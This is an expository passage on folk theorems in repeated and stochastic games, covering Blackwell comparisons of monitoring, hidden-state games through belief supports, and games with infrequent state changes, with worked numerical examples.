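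Both theorems let the strategies change with δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* instead requires one strategy profile to be an equilibrium for all δ close enough to 1. Under this requirement, with one state and imperfect public monitoring, players in almost all games can use only action profiles that are pure or are equilibria of the one-shot game.

### Better monitoring

When the rank conditions fail, better signals may enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs. Kim and Obara (2025) show in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games* which improvements in signals cannot shrink this set when players are very patient.

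By the usual test, due to David Blackwell, one source of information is better than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. In a repeated game with a fixed δ and a public lottery, a better source never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. Kim and Obara cite a counterexample showing that this does not extend to stochastic games. The next state is informative, but it also determines which payoffs are possible from then on, so the players cannot always use it as they would use a pure signal.

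Kim and Obara prove that the problem disappears in the limit as δ tends to 1, under a condition on the dimension of the payoff set. They also weaken Blackwell's test. Let q describe the old monitoring and q′ the new. The new monitoring is at least as good if, in every state s, there are non-negative weights c and noise probabilities φ such that

q(t, y | s, a) = Σ c(t′, y′) · φ(t, y | t′, y′) · q′(t′, y′ | s, a), with the sum over all pairs (t′, y′),

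for every action profile a. The weights and noise may depend on s but not on a. If all weights are 1, this is Blackwell's test.

For example, suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a signal reports after every stage whether both players cooperated, and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A new signal is wrong only 10 per cent of the time but arrives after just one stage in ten, at random. Neither signal is better by Blackwell's test. But in the stages when the new signal arrives, reversing it with probability 1/8 reproduces the old one, since 7/8 · 0.9 + 1/8 · 0.1 = 0.8. The new signal therefore passes the weaker test, with weight 10 when it arrives and 0 otherwise, and very patient players lose little by waiting for it.

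### When the state is hidden

Suppose now that the players see all actions but not the state. After each stage they receive a public signal y, and they start with the same belief μ about the state. They then always share the same belief, which Bayes' rule updates to

μ′(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) · q(s′, y | s, a) / Σₛ μ(s) · q(y | s, a).

In the 2019 version of *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, Yamamoto treats this belief as the state of a new game. All players know the belief, so the new game's state is observable, but it has infinitely many possible values. From any initial belief, the players can reach only finitely many others in a given number of stages. No belief is reachable from all others, so the beliefs never form a communicating set, and the finite-chain arguments for independence of the initial state do not apply.

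The initial belief can permanently affect the average payoff. In Yamamoto's example, the state alternates between A and B whatever the player does, and no signal reveals it. The player earns 1 for naming the current state and −1 otherwise. A player who knows the initial state can earn 1 at every stage, but one who considers both states equally likely can expect only 0. The balance equations allow a frequency vector in which the player always names the right state, but only a player who knows the initial state can achieve it. The state-action frequencies a player can achieve therefore depend on information as well as on transitions.

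Yamamoto's solution is to track only the *support* of the belief, the set of states that the players still consider possible, since there are only finitely many supports. A set of states is *globally accessible* if, from any belief, some sequence of actions leads with at least a fixed positive probability to a belief that rules out all states outside the set. A set is *uniformly transient* if it is not globally accessible but, under every pure strategy profile, play that starts with this support has a positive probability of reaching a globally accessible one. The game is *uniformly connected* if every set containing a single state is either globally accessible or uniformly transient.

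The alternating example fails this condition because an uninformed player never learns the state and an informed player never becomes uncertain. Yamamoto's model of a fishery whose fleets cannot count the fish satisfies the condition, because random births prevent the fleets from keeping perfect information about the stock.

In uniformly connected games, the feasible payoffs of very patient players do not depend on the initial belief. The proof starts from the fact that better information cannot lower the highest weighted payoff the players can jointly achieve, which makes this payoff a convex function of the belief. A convex function that is close to its maximum at a point well inside its domain is close to it everywhere, so one such belief is enough to show that the payoff is near its maximum at every belief with the same support. The min-max values need a separate condition, *robust connectedness*,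 which concerns whether the other players can steer the belief's support whatever player i does.

An earlier version by Yamamoto gives an example with two firms that cannot see whether demand is in a boom or a slump. The market stays in its current condition with probability 0.9 at each stage. A high price gives an expected total profit of 16.4 in a boom and 3.8 in a slump, while a low price gives 9.1 and 8.2. For a single stage, the high price is better if the probability of a boom is above 0.376. But demand at the high price also reveals more about the market, so firms maximising their joint discounted profit choose it above a lower threshold, which is 0.305 when δ = 0.7 and 0.275 when δ = 0.999. As δ rises, their maximum profit becomes almost the same for every initial belief.

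Yamamoto proves a folk theorem for games with public lotteries and a full-dimensional payoff set, provided that neither the feasible payoffs nor the min-max values depend on the initial belief in the limit as the discount factor δ tends to 1. After each stage of punishment, a public lottery continues it with probability p. Payoffs during the punishment then count as in a game with discount factor pδ, so the other players can use the min-max strategies for that game. Punishments of fixed length may not work, because the punished player's average payoff over that time can be well above the min-max value. The proof fixes p close to 1, then lets δ tend to 1, so that the rewards after the punishment matter more than the punishment itself.

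*We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (Yamamoto, 2017) extends the folk theorem to games in which both actions and states are hidden. Without conditions on how beliefs evolve, even two-player zero-sum games may have no uniform value when the state is hidden, a result of Bruno Ziliotto cited in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026). Every finite two-player zero-sum game with an observable state does have a uniform value.

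### When the state rarely changes

Players can also become patient because they act more often. A firm might adjust its prices daily while new technologies arrive once every few years. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) studies games whose stages become shorter, with a fixed rate of state changes per unit of time. The discount factor per stage, δ, tends to 1, but the probability of moving from s to s′ after a stage is (1 − δ) · γ(s′ | s, a), which tends to 0. The first change of state takes about 1/(1 − δ) stages, the same time scale as discounting.

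With two states and γ = 1 in both directions, this is the critical case c = 1 of the earlier switching example. The initial state then keeps extra discounted weight, so long-run frequencies give the wrong payoffs.

Pęski and Wiseman give an example of how this affects incentives. In state 1, player 1 can make an effort that lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by b. In state 2, the roles are reversed. Without effort, both players get 0. If both always make the effort, the payoffs are as follows.

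| Benefit b | Long-run average | Limit from a player's own state | Limit from the other's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

If the transition probabilities stayed fixed as δ tended to 1, patient players who see each other's actions could support effort for any b above 1. When the state rarely changes, b must be above 2, because the player who goes first bears the cost of effort for a long time before receiving anything. At b = 2, this player's payoff tends to 0 but is negative for every δ below 1, so in the only perfect public equilibrium players never make an effort, even if all actions are visible.

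To describe equilibrium payoffs in general, Pęski and Wiseman use a separate set V(s) for each initial state. If the players use action profile a until the state changes and then receive w(s′), their payoff in the limit is

[u(s, a) + Σ γ(s′ | s, a) · w(s′)] / [1 + Σ γ(s′ | s, a)]

Both sums are over all states s′ other than s.

Every payoff vector in V(s) must be a weighted average of such payoffs, with each w(s′) taken from V(s′). The vector must also give every player at least a min-max value that the others can enforce when later payoffs come from these same sets. The largest sets with both properties contain all limits of equilibrium payoffs. For almost all games with finitely many states, they contain only these limits if the sets have an interior and the signals satisfy rank conditions in every state.

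The min-max values must take later equilibrium payoffs into account. In one of their examples, play eventually moves to an absorbing state where player 2 can always secure 0, and every feasible payoff that gives player 2 at least 0 gives player 1 at least 4. Before the move, player 1 can secure 1 per stage. The two phases have equal discounted weight, so player 1 gets at least 2.5 in any perfect public equilibrium. If the others could punish player 1 in the absorbing state without regard to their own payoffs, the calculated min-max value would be only 0.5.

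Rare changes also make the state a poor monitor. Pęski and Wiseman consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gains an extra G. The only public evidence comes from changes of state, each of which reveals the actions just played. The rank conditions of Hörner and colleagues hold for every δ below 1, but a defection comes to light with probability only (1 − δ)γ, where γ is now the total rate of change. The punishment can cost the defector at most 1 per stage from then on, so permanent cooperation requires

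(1 − δ)G ≤ δ · (1 − δ)γ · 1, or G ≤ δγ.

As stages get shorter, the gain from one defection and the chance of detecting it shrink in the same proportion. So if G exceeds γ, the players cannot sustain cooperation, however short the stages are.
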